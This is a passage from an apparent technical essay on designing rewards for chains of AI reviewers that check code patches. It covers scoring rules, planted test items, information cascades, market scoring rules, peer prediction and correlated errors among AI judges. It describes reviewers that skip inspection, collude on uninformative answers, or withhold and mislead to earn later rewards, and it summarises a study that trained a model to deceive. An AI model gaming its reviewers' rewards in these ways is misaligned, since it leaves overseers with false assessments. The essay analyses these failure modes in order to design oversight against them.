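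That remedy still assumes the engineer is equally accurate on flagged and unflagged patches, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that she may not be. It also makes rewards rarer and larger, which adds noise to training. They have not worked out the equilibrium of the full protocol, and their experiments did not use it.

### Paying for inspection

So far, we have assumed that the reviewer already has a belief and only needs a reason to state it. But forming a good belief takes work, and an honest reviewer might not do any. If a share b of patches is flawed, a reviewer that reads nothing can truthfully state b every time and score 1 − b(1 − b) on average. A reviewer whose inspection reveals the truth scores 1. Inspection therefore raises the average score by b(1 − b) per unit of reward, which is 0.25 when half of all patches are flawed and 0.0099 when 1% are. The reviewer in Agarwal and colleagues'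 game stopped checking for the same reason once the solver became reliable.

To keep inspection worthwhile, the operator can plant patches whose condition it already knows. If 10% of the items are planted flawed patches and another 10% are planted sound ones, between 10% and 90% of the items the reviewer sees are flawed, however many of the solver's own patches are flawed. Perfect inspection then gains the reviewer at least 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per unit of reward. If the effort of an inspection is worth 1 point to the reviewer and each item has a 5% chance of an audit, the operator has to multiply the score by at least 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.09), or about 222.

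| Planted items | Flaw rate stays between | Smallest gain from perfect inspection | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% flawed and 1% sound | 1% and 99% | 0.0099 | 2,020 |
| 10% flawed and 10% sound | 10% and 90% | 0.09 | 222 |
| 25% flawed and 25% sound | 25% and 75% | 0.1875 | 107 |

Imperfect inspection requires a larger multiplier. At a flaw rate of 10%, a check that flags 90% of flawed patches and 10% of sound ones gains only about 0.035, so the multiplier must rise from 222 to about 570. For a trained model, the disincentive to inspect is whatever penalty the training procedure places on long reasoning or running tests. If there is no penalty, any positive gain is enough in principle, though the model may learn very slowly from a small one.

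The operator could also score every planted item, since it already knows the answers and needs no audit. With 20% of items planted, this cuts the multiplier from 222 to about 17. But the reviewer's best report is then the probability that an item is flawed given that it is scored. Before any inspection, that probability is between 42% and 58%, even if nearly all of the solver's patches are sound. The operator would have to convert the reports back, or weight the scores as in random review.

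Planted items work only if the reviewer cannot recognize them. If the planted flaws are cruder than real ones, or the planted patches come from public code that the reviewer saw in training, the reviewer can inspect the planted items carefully and skip the rest. The best source is probably the same solver's patches that the engineer has already audited.

Trust in reviewer 1 gives reviewer 2 another reason to skip inspection. If reviewer 1 has a good record and reports that a patch is sound, reviewer 2 may already be 99% sure. Inspecting the patch then adds only about 0.01 to its expected score, however many flawed patches the operator has planted. Reviewer 2's effort therefore depends on its belief about reviewer 1 unless it submits its own estimate before seeing reviewer 1's, or the operator attaches misleading reports to some planted patches. Scoring each report only by how much it improves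 on the last, which the next section covers, does not change the gain from inspecting, because reviewer 2 cannot change the earlier report.

### What a flag means

Even a reviewer that inspects everything and reports honestly may need a belief about the solver. Suppose reviewer 1's check flags 90% of flawed patches and 10% of sound ones, and it flags this patch. If half of the solver's patches are flawed, the chance that this one is flawed is 90%. If only 10% are flawed, out of 100 patches the check flags 9 of the 10 flawed ones and 9 of the 90 sound ones, so the chance is 50%. Honest reporting is dominant in both cases, but the probability an honest reviewer reports depends on how often the solver's patches are flawed.

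This is only a first-order belief, and a trained reviewer may have absorbed the solver's error rate without representing it anywhere. If half the patches in its training data were flawed, it will report a 90% chance of a flaw after a flag, and it will keep doing so when a better solver has lowered the correct figure to 50%. An operator that knows the solver's old and new error rates can correct for this. The odds of a flaw before inspection were 1 to 1 in training and are now 1 to 9, so the operator divides the reported odds of 9 to 1 by nine and gets 1 to 1, or 50%.

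Asking a coarser question can remove the need for the belief. Suppose reviewer 1 reports only whether its check flagged the patch, and the operator scores a flag as a stated probability of 0.9 and no flag as 0.1. Under the quadratic rule, the reviewer expects a better score from whichever number is closer to its belief, so it should report a flag when it thinks the chance of a flaw is above 50%. After a real flag, that chance is above 50% if the flaw rate is above 10%. When the check finds nothing, it is below 50% if the flaw rate is below 90%. Planted items keep the flaw rate between 10% and 90%, so reporting what the check found is best whatever the solver does.

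The drawback is that strong and weak evidence look the same in the report. The range of flaw rates also narrows quickly as the check gets worse. If a check flags 60% of flawed patches and 40% of sound ones, reviewer 1 should follow it only if the flaw rate is between 40% and 60%.

The operator can instead publish the rates it has measured. It can use random review to estimate how often the solver's patches are flawed, and planted items to measure how often each reviewer misses a flaw or raises a false alarm. With the earlier estimate of 12%, a flag from the 90%-accurate check means a 55% chance of a flaw. If the true rate is 10% or 14%, the correct figure is 50% or 59%, so moderate errors in the estimate have a limited effect here.

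With published rates, a stage trusts the operator's measurements instead of relying on its own belief about another stage. The rates go out of date when the solver changes, and an average over all patches may be inaccurate for a particular patch if, say, the solver makes most of its mistakes in code that handles refunds.

Separate error rates also say nothing about whether two reviewers make the *same* mistakes. Suppose 10% of patches are flawed and both reviewers, each with the 90%-accurate check, flag one. If their errors are independent, the chance of a flaw is 90%. If the reviewers are copies of one model and always err together, the second flag adds nothing and the chance is still 50%. The operator would have to publish how often each combination of reports turned out to be right, and this takes many more audited or planted patches. (A later section asks whether comparing reviewers with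 one another can save audits.)

### Paying for answers that nobody checks

Auditing whole patches may be too expensive even at a rate of 5%. A *rational proof* uses a scoring rule to get the right answer to a large computation while checking only a tiny part of it. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) introduced the idea with a powerful prover, Merlin, and a verifier, Arthur, who has little computing power but can pay.

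Their main example is a counting problem. A logical formula has n variables, each either true or false, and Arthur wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ assignments satisfy it. Merlin states a number y. Arthur picks one assignment at random, checks whether it satisfies the formula, and pays Merlin by Brier's rule as if he had forecast "yes" with probability y/2ⁿ. That forecast equals the true probability only if y is the true count, so Merlin earns the most on average by reporting the true count. Merlin only has to find the count, and Arthur never verifies it.

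In the payments pipeline, the solver could state how many of 10,000 customers its patch charges wrongly, and the engineer could check one customer at random. Under the quadratic rule, the solver maximizes its expected payment by stating the true number. The rewinding method of Guan and colleagues needed more checks and a question whose answer stays the same despite a few errors, but it could catch a false answer. Because a rational proof cannot detect false answers, it relies entirely on the payment to discourage them.

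Azar and Micali showed that one message from Merlin is enough for every counting problem of this type (the class #P), which ordinary proofs of the same length probably cannot handle. But the incentive can be extremely weak. If the solver's number is off by one customer, its average score falls by (1/10,000)², or one part in a hundred million, and if it is off by 100 customers, the score falls by only one part in ten thousand. Honesty is dominant in theory, but the slightest effort needed to count carefully would outweigh the incentive, and a training algorithm would probably never detect the difference.

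Azar and Micali assume that Merlin has unlimited computing power, so he loses nothing by spending time on an answer. Campanelli and Gennaro (2015), in *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs*, found that this assumption matters when a prover answers many questions in a row, because a quick wrong answer leaves time to collect more rewards. Suppose the true share of wrongly charged customers is 10%, and finding it takes an hour. The honest answer earns 0.91 points on average, while guessing one half takes a second and earns 0.75. In an hour, the guesser could answer 3,600 questions and earn 2,700 points.

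Campanelli and Gennaro therefore require that a prover cannot earn more than an honest one by spending the same total effort on dishonest answers, and they give a protocol that achieves this for certain computations. Their later work extends such protocols to computations that use limited memory. If the memory is small enough, the verifier can run in less time than it takes to read the whole input. *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, by Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, studies the related case in which the prover's computing power is also limited.

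The reviewers in the payments pipeline face the same temptation if they can choose how many patches to review. The simplest protection is to assign each reviewer a fixed number. Otherwise, the operator can subtract 0.91 from every quadratic score before multiplying it. When planted items keep the flaw rate between 10% and 90%, a reviewer that reads nothing averages at most 0.91 before the subtraction, so it can't profit by reviewing more patches. A reviewer that inspects perfectly still earns 0.09 per unit. A quick, shallow reading might still earn more per minute than a careful one. To rule that out, the operator would have to measure how accuracy rises with reading time.

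## How much of what the stages know reaches the final decision?

Even if every reviewer reports honestly, much of what they know may never reach the operator. How much gets through depends on what each reviewer is allowed to say and what it sees before reporting. To compare designs, suppose that half of all patches are flawed and that each reviewer's reading of a patch, its *signal*, is right 70% of the time. One reviewer's mistake on a given patch doesn't make another's more likely. Each reviewer's reward depends only on its own report and an audit, so no reviewer gains by stating something it doesn't believe.

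### When reviewers see earlier verdicts

In the simplest chain, each reviewer reads all the earlier verdicts and then says "flawed" or "sound". Reviewer 1 reports its own signal. If reviewer 2's signal agrees, reviewer 2 gives the same verdict. If its signal disagrees, the two signals cancel out and leave a 50% chance of a flaw. We assume a reviewer in this position follows its own signal, so the first two verdicts reveal the first two signals.

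Suppose the first two verdicts are both "sound", but reviewer 3 sees what looks like a flaw. A signal that is right 70% of the time changes the odds by a factor of 7/3, so the odds that the patch is sound are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or 70%. Reviewer 3 should therefore say "sound". It would have said the same without seeing a flaw, so reviewer 4 learns nothing from its verdict. Reviewer 4 and everyone after it are in the same position, so they could all see signs of the flaw and still report "sound".

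In an *information cascade*, agents rationally ignore their own information and follow earlier decisions. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and separate work by Abhijit Banerjee the same year showed that these cascades can settle on the wrong choice even though the agents together know enough to choose correctly.

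The first two signals are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases they cancel out, and reviewer 3 starts again as if it were first. A long chain therefore settles on the right verdict with probability 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%. On average, only about 3.4 signals count before the cascade begins. A majority of eleven independent verdicts is right 92.2% of the time, and even seven verdicts, at 87.4%, are enough to beat the chain.

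How reviewers break ties matters a lot. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for reviewers who toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, which puts the long chain's accuracy at only 75.3%. With coin tosses, reviewer 2 sometimes copies reviewer 1 by chance, and reviewer 3 mistakes this for confirmation. A reviewer that slightly overrates its own reading never copies in this way, so its overconfidence helps the reviewers after it.

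Improving one reviewer can make the whole chain worse. If reviewer 1 is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, reviewer 2 should defer to reviewer 1 whenever they disagree. Reviewer 2's verdict then adds no information, so the later reviewers defer too, and the chain's accuracy falls from 84.5% to 71%. The risk is higher if the solver gives its verdict first, because it usually has the best information about its patch. As a remedy, the 2021 survey mentions the practice of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, whose judges voted in order from least to most senior.

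A cascade can even begin with the first reviewer. *Steering the Herd* (2025), which studies chains of agents who see all earlier actions, states that an agent's action reveals its signal only while the shared belief lies between 1 − q and q, where q is the accuracy of the signal. With 70% accuracy, the shared chance of a flaw has to be between 30% and 70%. If only one patch in ten is flawed, a reviewer whose signal indicates a flaw still thinks the patch is 79% likely to be sound, so reviewer 1 approves everything. The operator could get reviewer 1 to follow its signal by rewarding correct verdicts on flawed patches nine times as much as correct verdicts on sound ones.

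Cascades are also fragile. After two verdicts of "sound", public evidence of a flaw that is only as strong as one reviewer's signal is enough to make the next reviewer rely on its own reading. An operator could use this by publishing the result of an independent test partway through the chain.

Whether language models form cascades in practice is less clear. Many experiments show a model a ready-made majority answer and measure how often it conforms. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out that a cascade also needs feedback, in which the agents' own answers become the evidence that later agents follow. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined one reported herd effect and found that it shrank, and in some set-ups vanished, when agents discussed the question in their own words instead of reading a tally of answers. The tally also resembled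 a classic psychology experiment so closely that the models recognized its purpose. But a chain that passes along only verdicts is more like the tally than the discussion. Better reasoning would not prevent a cascade, since reviewer 3 in the example already reasons correctly.

### Passing one verdict down the line

Suppose each reviewer sees only its own evidence and the previous reviewer's verdict. For reviewer 2, each of these is right 70% of the time, so when they disagree it can do no better than pick one. Its verdict is therefore also right 70% of the time, which leaves reviewer 3 in the same position. The last verdict is no more reliable than the first, however long the chain is.

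The operator could instead tell reviewers to follow a more sophisticated rule than giving the verdict they think is likelier. *On Learning with Finite Memory* (2012) proves that when signals have limited strength and each agent sees only its predecessor's decision, no rule makes the chance of error approach zero. Such a rule does exist if each agent sees the last two decisions. But it would require some reviewers to give verdicts they think are probably wrong, and the audit reward would penalize them for it.

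Engineers have studied the same problem for sensors in a line. Each sensor combines its own observation with a one-bit message from the sensor before it, then sends one bit to the next. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win proved in 2008 that if the observations are independent and follow the same distribution given the truth, the last sensor's chance of error falls more slowly than exponentially as the line grows. This is true even if the designer chooses every sensor's rule to make the last decision as accurate as possible. If the sensors all report directly to one centre, the error can fall exponentially. With the 70% signals and a majority vote, the error rate is 7.8% for eleven reviewers and 2.6% for twenty-one.

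The error in a line can approach zero only if some observations are almost conclusive. Code review sometimes provides these, because a failing test can prove that a patch is flawed. A reviewer that finds a failing test can break a cascade of "sound" verdicts. Proving that a patch is sound is much harder, so a mistaken cascade of "flawed" verdicts could last longer.

### Blind reviews

If the reviewers cannot see one another's reports, no cascade can form. Each reviewer gives its own verdict, and the operator applies a fixed rule, such as a majority vote. This design has the simplest incentives of any in this section. A reviewer still needs to know roughly how often the solver makes mistakes, but it needs no beliefs about the other reviewers. Under the audit reward, it also has no reason to vote strategically.

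The drawback of blind review is that reviewers can't build on one another's findings. Reviewer 1 might notice that a function in the patch can return an empty list, while reviewer 2 knows that another part of the program crashes on empty lists. Neither fact alone shows a flaw. In a chain, reviewer 2 could put them together, but reviewing blind, both may approve the patch.

Blind verdicts also don't show how strong each reviewer's evidence is. Suppose each reviewer has good evidence half the time, and is then right in 90% of cases, but otherwise guesses. Each reviewer is right 70% of the time, and a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time. If the reviewers instead state probabilities and the operator multiplies the odds, the decision is right 85.9% of the time because the guesses no longer affect it.

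An operator can combine blind review with a chain. If ten reviewers give blind verdicts and an eleventh reads them all before deciding, the final verdict is right 92.2% of the time, the same as with a majority vote of eleven. The last reviewer can also connect the others' findings if they attach them to their verdicts. But its own signal changes the verdict only when the first ten split evenly, which happens about 10% of the time, so it has little reason to read the patch carefully.

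### Requiring every reviewer's approval

The rule for combining reports also matters. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organizations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project needs approval at every level, while in a *polyarchy* any one member can approve it. The table shows the results for three independent reviewers who each approve 90% of sound patches and 20% of flawed ones.

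| Approvals needed | Sound patches accepted | Flawed patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Any one | 99.9% | 48.8% |

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one patch in ten is flawed, requiring all three approvals instead of two keeps out about 10 more flawed patches per thousand, but rejects 219 more sound ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a flawed patch harms the operator at least 23 times as much as rejecting a sound one, as it might for a program that handles payments.

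Serial approval also saves effort, because the process can stop at the first rejection. A flawed patch needs 1.24 reviews on average and a sound one 2.71, whereas a committee in which every member reviews each patch needs three. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weigh such savings against the benefit of more thorough evaluation to find the best size for each type of organization.

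However, stopping early leaks information. If only approved patches move on, reviewer 3 can infer that the first two reviewers approved the patch, even if it cannot see their reports. When half of all patches are flawed, those two approvals make the odds 20.25 to 1 that the patch is sound. An objection is eight times as likely for a flawed patch as for a sound one, so even if reviewer 3 sees a problem, the odds are still 2.5 to 1 that the patch is sound. If reviewer 3 is rewarded for correct verdicts, it should therefore approve everything it receives, which raises the share of flawed patches that get through from 0.8% to 4%. To prevent this, the operator has to send later reviewers the rejected patches too, which eliminates the saving from stopping early.

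### From verdicts to probabilities

A chain loses less information if reviewers can give more precise reports. Bikhchandani and colleagues study agents who choose from evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1 and are penalized by the squared distance between their choice and the truth, which matches the quadratic rule from the previous section. Their model gives the following results for signals that are right 70% of the time.

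| Probabilities a reviewer may state | How often a long chain leads to the right decision |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 84.5% |
| 0, 1/2 or 1 | 50% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 | 92.7% |
| Five values, 0 to 1 in steps of 1/4 | 96.7% |
| Eleven values, 0 to 1 in steps of 1/10 | 98.6% |

Adding "unsure" as a third option removes all the information from the reviewers' reports. Reviewer 1 scores 0.75 for certain by stating 1/2 ("unsure"), but only 0.7 on average by stating 0 or 1, so it states 1/2 whatever it sees. Every later reviewer does the same, and the operator's decision is no better than a coin toss. With weaker signals, even a fine scale may not help. For signals that are right 51% of the time, 49 options are no better than three.

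Fine scales also require partial credit for near misses. In Banerjee's model, agents can choose any number between 0 and 1 but earn a reward only for choosing exactly the right one. A small adjustment to an earlier agent's choice then earns nothing, so agents either copy that choice or abandon it, and wrong cascades still form. The same could happen if reviewers earned points only for naming the exact line that causes a crash.

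If reviewers can state any probability, each report can reveal the whole signal. Starting from even odds, each sign of a flaw multiplies the odds of a flaw by 7/3, and each clean reading divides them by 7/3. After three signs of a flaw and one clean reading, the odds are (7/3)², or 5.44 to 1, so the reported probability is 84.5%. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues prove in *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2010) that when signals are independent given the truth, a reviewer that knows another's honest probability can combine it with its own signal as well as if it had seen the other's signal. Each reviewer in a chain therefore needs only the latest probability and its own signal, and the last of eleven reviewers is right 92.2% of the time, the same as a majority of eleven blind verdicts.

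### Paying each report for its improvement

If the operator pays every reviewer a full score, the total payment grows with the length of the chain, and a reviewer that copies the previous number earns as much as the reviewer that produced it. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the *market scoring rule*, which avoids both problems by paying each reviewer the score of its own report minus the score of the report before it. In effect, as *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) explains, each participant pays the previous one's score.

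Suppose the operator starts with a probability of 0.5 and uses the quadratic rule. Reviewers 1 and 2 see signs of a flaw, and reviewer 3 does not.

| Reviewer | Reported probability of a flaw | Payment if the patch is flawed | Payment if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.160 | −0.240 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.066 | −0.224 |
| 3 | 0.700 | −0.066 | 0.224 |
| Total | | 0.160 | −0.240 |

The total payment depends only on the first and last reports. If s(r) is the score of report r, the payments are s(r₁) − s(r₀), s(r₂) − s(r₁) and s(r₃) − s(r₂). Each middle score is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to s(r₃) − s(r₀). The operator therefore never pays more than 0.25 points in total per audited patch, however many reviewers take part. One audit is enough to score them all.

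A reviewer that moves once does best by reporting honestly. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) notes that the reviewer cannot control the subtracted score, so it does not change which report earns the most. Later reviewers cannot affect the payment either, so the reward is insulated, as defined in an earlier section. A reviewer with nothing to add can repeat the last number and earn zero.

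Hanson's preferred version uses a logarithmic score. A reviewer that changes the probability of the true outcome from r to r′ earns b log(r′/r), where b sets the size of the payments. This score helps when reviewers estimate several connected things. For example, a reviewer can revise the chance that customers pay twice *if* the program crashes without changing the estimated chance of a crash. Hanson proves that only the logarithmic rule has this property when there are three or more possible outcomes. But a reviewer that gives the true outcome a probability of zero loses an unlimited amount.

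The reward for reading a patch shrinks as the chain's probability approaches 0% or 100%. Under the quadratic rule, a reading earns 0.04 points on average when the current probability is 50%, but only about 0.0007 at 96.7%. Awarding full scores would not change this gain, as the previous section explained.

### Trusting the previous number

A reviewer always does best by reporting what it believes, but what it should believe depends on whether it trusts the earlier reports. Suppose reviewer 1 is badly trained and gives every patch a 0.7 probability of a flaw. If reviewer 2 then sees a sign of a flaw, the right probability is 0.7, but a reviewer that trusts the earlier report will state 0.845 and lose 0.021 points on average. Blind reviewers avoid this problem because they don't see the earlier reports.

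If each reviewer moves once, reviewer 2 only needs to know how accurate reviewer 1 is and believe that reviewer 1 responds to its own reward to justify trusting it. This is close to the standard of strategic simplicity. Reviewer 2 may also learn in training how much weight to give reviewer 1's reports, without reasoning about incentives, but that weight will be wrong if reviewer 1 later changes.

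Reviewer 3 has more difficulty knowing how far to trust the earlier reviewers when the strength of the evidence varies. Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 both state 0.7. Reviewer 2 may have trusted reviewer 1 and found nothing new, in which case 0.7 is right. Or it may have ignored reviewer 1 and found independent evidence of a flaw, in which case the two findings together justify 0.845. To tell these cases apart, reviewer 3 needs a belief about what reviewer 2 believed about reviewer 1. The operator could avoid this by asking each reviewer to state the strength of its new evidence separately, and scoring that statement too.

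### Speaking twice

A reviewer that can report more than once may do better by withholding information at first. Suppose two functions in the patch each have an independent 20% chance of reversing the sign of a refund. Two reversals cancel, so refunds are wrong only if exactly one function reverses the sign, which has a 32% chance. Reviewer 1 can read only the first function and reviewer 2 only the second. Reviewer 1 reports first, then reviewer 2, and then reviewer 1 may report again.

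| Reviewer 1's first move | Average payment to reviewer 1 | Average payment to reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.058 | 0.160 |
| Repeats the starting estimate of 0.32 | 0.160 | 0.058 |

If reviewer 1 is honest, its report of 0.8 or 0.2 reveals what the first function does. Reviewer 2 then knows the answer for certain and earns most of the reward. If reviewer 1 instead reports nothing new, and reviewer 2 treats that report as uninformative, reviewer 2 reveals its half first and reviewer 1 completes the answer. Reviewer 1 could also mislead reviewer 2 and then earn points by correcting reviewer 2's mistake.

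In the main example, where each reviewer has a separate 70% signal about the same patch, a reviewer scores better by reporting first than by waiting. The first report earns 0.04 points on average and the second only 0.029, because the two signals partly repeat each other. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under the logarithmic rule, honesty is the only equilibrium when signals are independent *given the truth*, as they are here, even if participants move repeatedly. If signals are instead independent *before* anyone knows the truth, as with the two functions, immediate honesty is not an equilibrium, and with unlimited moves no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite time.

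Chen and colleagues propose reducing the payments for later reports, which makes waiting less attractive. In their model, the estimate then approaches the fully informed one exponentially. The simpler solution for a pipeline is to let each reviewer report only once. Even when their result favours honesty, it holds in equilibrium, so a reviewer that reports twice still needs to expect the others to be honest.

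### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

All the comparisons so far assume that reviewers make independent mistakes, which is a poor description of current language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of pairs of AI judges. A standard formula for the effective number of independent votes is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation, and it gives 2.18 for the paper's nine judges. At the same correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

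Better models may still make the same errors as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Choosing reviewers from different developers should therefore help, but probably won't make their errors independent.

To see the effect on each design in a simple model, suppose that all eleven reviewers share a single signal for 39% of patches, which is right 70% of the time, and that their signals are independent for the rest. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is then 0.39. The reviewers behave as if every signal were independent.

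| Design with eleven reviewers | Right decisions, independent errors | Right decisions, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees only the previous verdict | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Each sees all earlier verdicts | 84.3% | 78.7% |
| Blind verdicts and a majority vote | 92.2% | 83.5% |
| Each states a visible probability | 92.2% | 83.5% |

Shared signals also weaken serial approval. If the three reviewers from the earlier table receive the same signal for 39% of patches, all three approve 8.3% of flawed patches, up from 0.8%.

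The chain of probabilities is still more accurate than visible verdicts, but the probabilities it reports become much too extreme. If all eleven reviewers see a flaw, each multiplies the odds by 7/3, and the last one reports a 99.99% chance of a flaw. The true chance in this model is only 71%, because complete agreement usually means that the reviewers share one signal. An operator who acts automatically on any probability above 99% would make many mistakes.

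Blind probabilities lead to the same error unless the operator measures the correlation and corrects for it. In a visible chain, the market scoring rule rewards the reviewers for making the correction themselves. If reviewer 2 is an exact copy of reviewer 1, it loses points on average by raising the probability from 0.7 to 0.845, and scores zero by repeating 0.7. Training on audited patches should therefore teach it to repeat the number, whereas an audit reward for blind reports would give both copies full credit. The operator can also use each reviewer's average score to measure how much it adds to the reviewers before it, and replace one that adds nothing.

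## What is gained by scoring reviewers against one another?

The market scoring rule, like every other audit-based score, rewards a reviewer only after an engineer has checked the patch. Peer scoring doesn't need this check, because the operator compares the reviewer's report with another reviewer's report on the same patch. Every patch can therefore produce a reward, but each reviewer again needs beliefs about the others.

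Rewarding reviewers simply for agreeing can penalize honest reports. Suppose 10% of patches are flawed and each reviewer's reading is right 70% of the time. When a reviewer sees a flaw, there is still a 62% chance that a colleague sees none, so the reviewer has a higher expected reward if it says "sound".

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) avoids this with peer prediction, which treats each report as a forecast of the other reviewer's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. Suppose half of all patches are flawed and two reviewers, each right 70% of the time, work blind. A reviewer that sees a flaw should expect the other to see one with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, and a reviewer that sees none should expect it with probability 42%. The operator therefore scores "flawed" as a forecast of 0.58 and "sound" as a forecast of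 0.42, here using the quadratic rule.

| Reviewer 1's report | Score if reviewer 2 says "flawed" | Score if reviewer 2 says "sound" | Average if reviewer 1 saw a flaw and reviewer 2 is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | 0.824 | 0.664 | 0.756 |
| "Sound" | 0.664 | 0.824 | 0.731 |

Honesty earns a reviewer about 0.026 points per patch. If the operator instead read the two reports as 0.7 and 0.3 and scored them against an audit, honesty would earn 0.16 points per audited patch. Peer scoring therefore gives these reviewers as strong an incentive as auditing 16% of patches, without using any of the engineer's time.

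But honesty is now only an equilibrium, so it is guaranteed to be a reviewer's best strategy only when the other reviewer is honest. If reviewer 2 calls every patch sound, reviewer 1 scores 0.824 by doing the same and 0.744 by reporting what it sees. When both call every patch sound, they score higher than if both were honest, and the operator learns nothing. Such *uninformative equilibria* exist under every peer-prediction method, because a reviewer whose colleagues ignore the patch has no reason to examine it.

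In a chain, each stage would also have to submit a blind report first, because reviewer 2 would otherwise do best by copying reviewer 1.

### Which beliefs honesty needs

Bergemann and colleagues give a two-agent example that shows exactly what each agent has to believe. Restated for a patch release, the example starts with a patch that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, both agents find nothing wrong, which makes them type H. If it is unsafe, one agent, picked at random, finds a problem and is type L, while the other is type H. Each agent wants to release the patch, but the human wants both to release it if it is safe and neither to release it otherwise.

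A type H agent believes with probability 2/3 that the other agent is type H, and a type L agent is certain that the other is type H. Each agent reports its type. Its score is twice the probability that an agent of the reported type would give to the other's report, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities that such an agent would give to H and L. A further payment cancels the agent's wish to release the patch, and an unlimited penalty stops it from departing from the human's rule, so only the score can influence its report.

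| Report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L | Average for a true H | Average for a true L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The averages assume that the other agent is honest, in which case either type earns 2/9 more by being honest than by lying. But if the other agent always reports H, an agent of type H earns 7/9 by being honest and 1 by lying, so honesty loses it 2/9. If the other agent always reports L, both types should report H. It is therefore an equilibrium for the first agent to always report L and the second to always report H. Neither agent then reveals anything, they release no patches, and the human gets the right result half the time.

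An agent does better by reporting H if it thinks the chance that the other will report H is below 5/6, and by reporting L if it thinks the chance is above 5/6. For both types to report honestly, type H agents must put this chance below 5/6 and type L agents must put it above. The designer must also know the agents' beliefs to set the scores. If training had left type H agents 90% sure that the other was type H, they would lie even if the other reported honestly.

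Bergemann and colleagues prove that a designer can make any feasible rule an equilibrium by applying a large enough multiplier to the score, provided that different types hold different beliefs about the others. They treat rewards to AI agents as free and unlimited, but the multiplier may have to be very large. If a false report is worth one extra point to a reviewer that is right 70% of the time, the multiplier has to be about 20. For reviewers that are right 51% of the time, it has to be about 3 million, because what one sees barely changes what it expects from the other.

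### Training language models on peer scores

An operator rarely knows what language models believe about one another. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) therefore uses another model, the expert, to predict one participant's answer twice, once with and once without seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of the probability the expert gives to the first participant's answer. If that probability rises from 10% to 20%, the score is log 2, about 0.69. The idea is that an honest and informative answer helps the expert more than a misleading one.

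Researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. To restore its accuracy, they then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, without using any correct answers as a reference. The participants were four copies of the model, one instructed to deceive, and the only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the ratings of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

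Peer scores separated honest from deceptive answers better when the participants were much larger than the expert. They still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size, whereas AI judges that rated answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert cannot work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the answer it reads. Honest answers therefore help it more, and deceptive ones mislead it more.

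The detailed results are less regular. With Qwen2.5-7B as the participant, a half-billion-parameter expert scored the honest answer above the deceptive one on 80% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert from the same family did so on only 44%, which is worse than chance, and a 7-billion-parameter one did so on 74%. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert were negatively correlated with correctness (−0.16), while ratings from a judge of that size were positively correlated (0.24). A strong reviewer may therefore be more useful as a judge than as an expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, which again requires some trusted checks.

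The scores also depended on the other participants. With Mistral-7B as the expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

Their first theorem makes honesty an equilibrium, and the one with the highest payoff, if all participants and experts share the same prior. A second theorem allows different priors but needs many participants and many experts. Suppose there are two possible answers and moderate disagreement (the two constants that measure it add up to 2). To ensure with 95% confidence that lying gains at most 0.1, the bound requires about 1,300 participants and as many experts. This is only a sufficient condition, and the experiments worked with far fewer, but the theorem offers little assurance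 for a pipeline with two reviewers.

### Does peer scoring reduce the number of audits?

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found that adding peer scores to audits can increase the number of audits an operator needs. In their model, each reviewer can get a useful signal with effort or a useless one without any. The useless signal might be whether a patch has more than 100 lines. All reviewers see the same length, so they can agree perfectly without reading any code.

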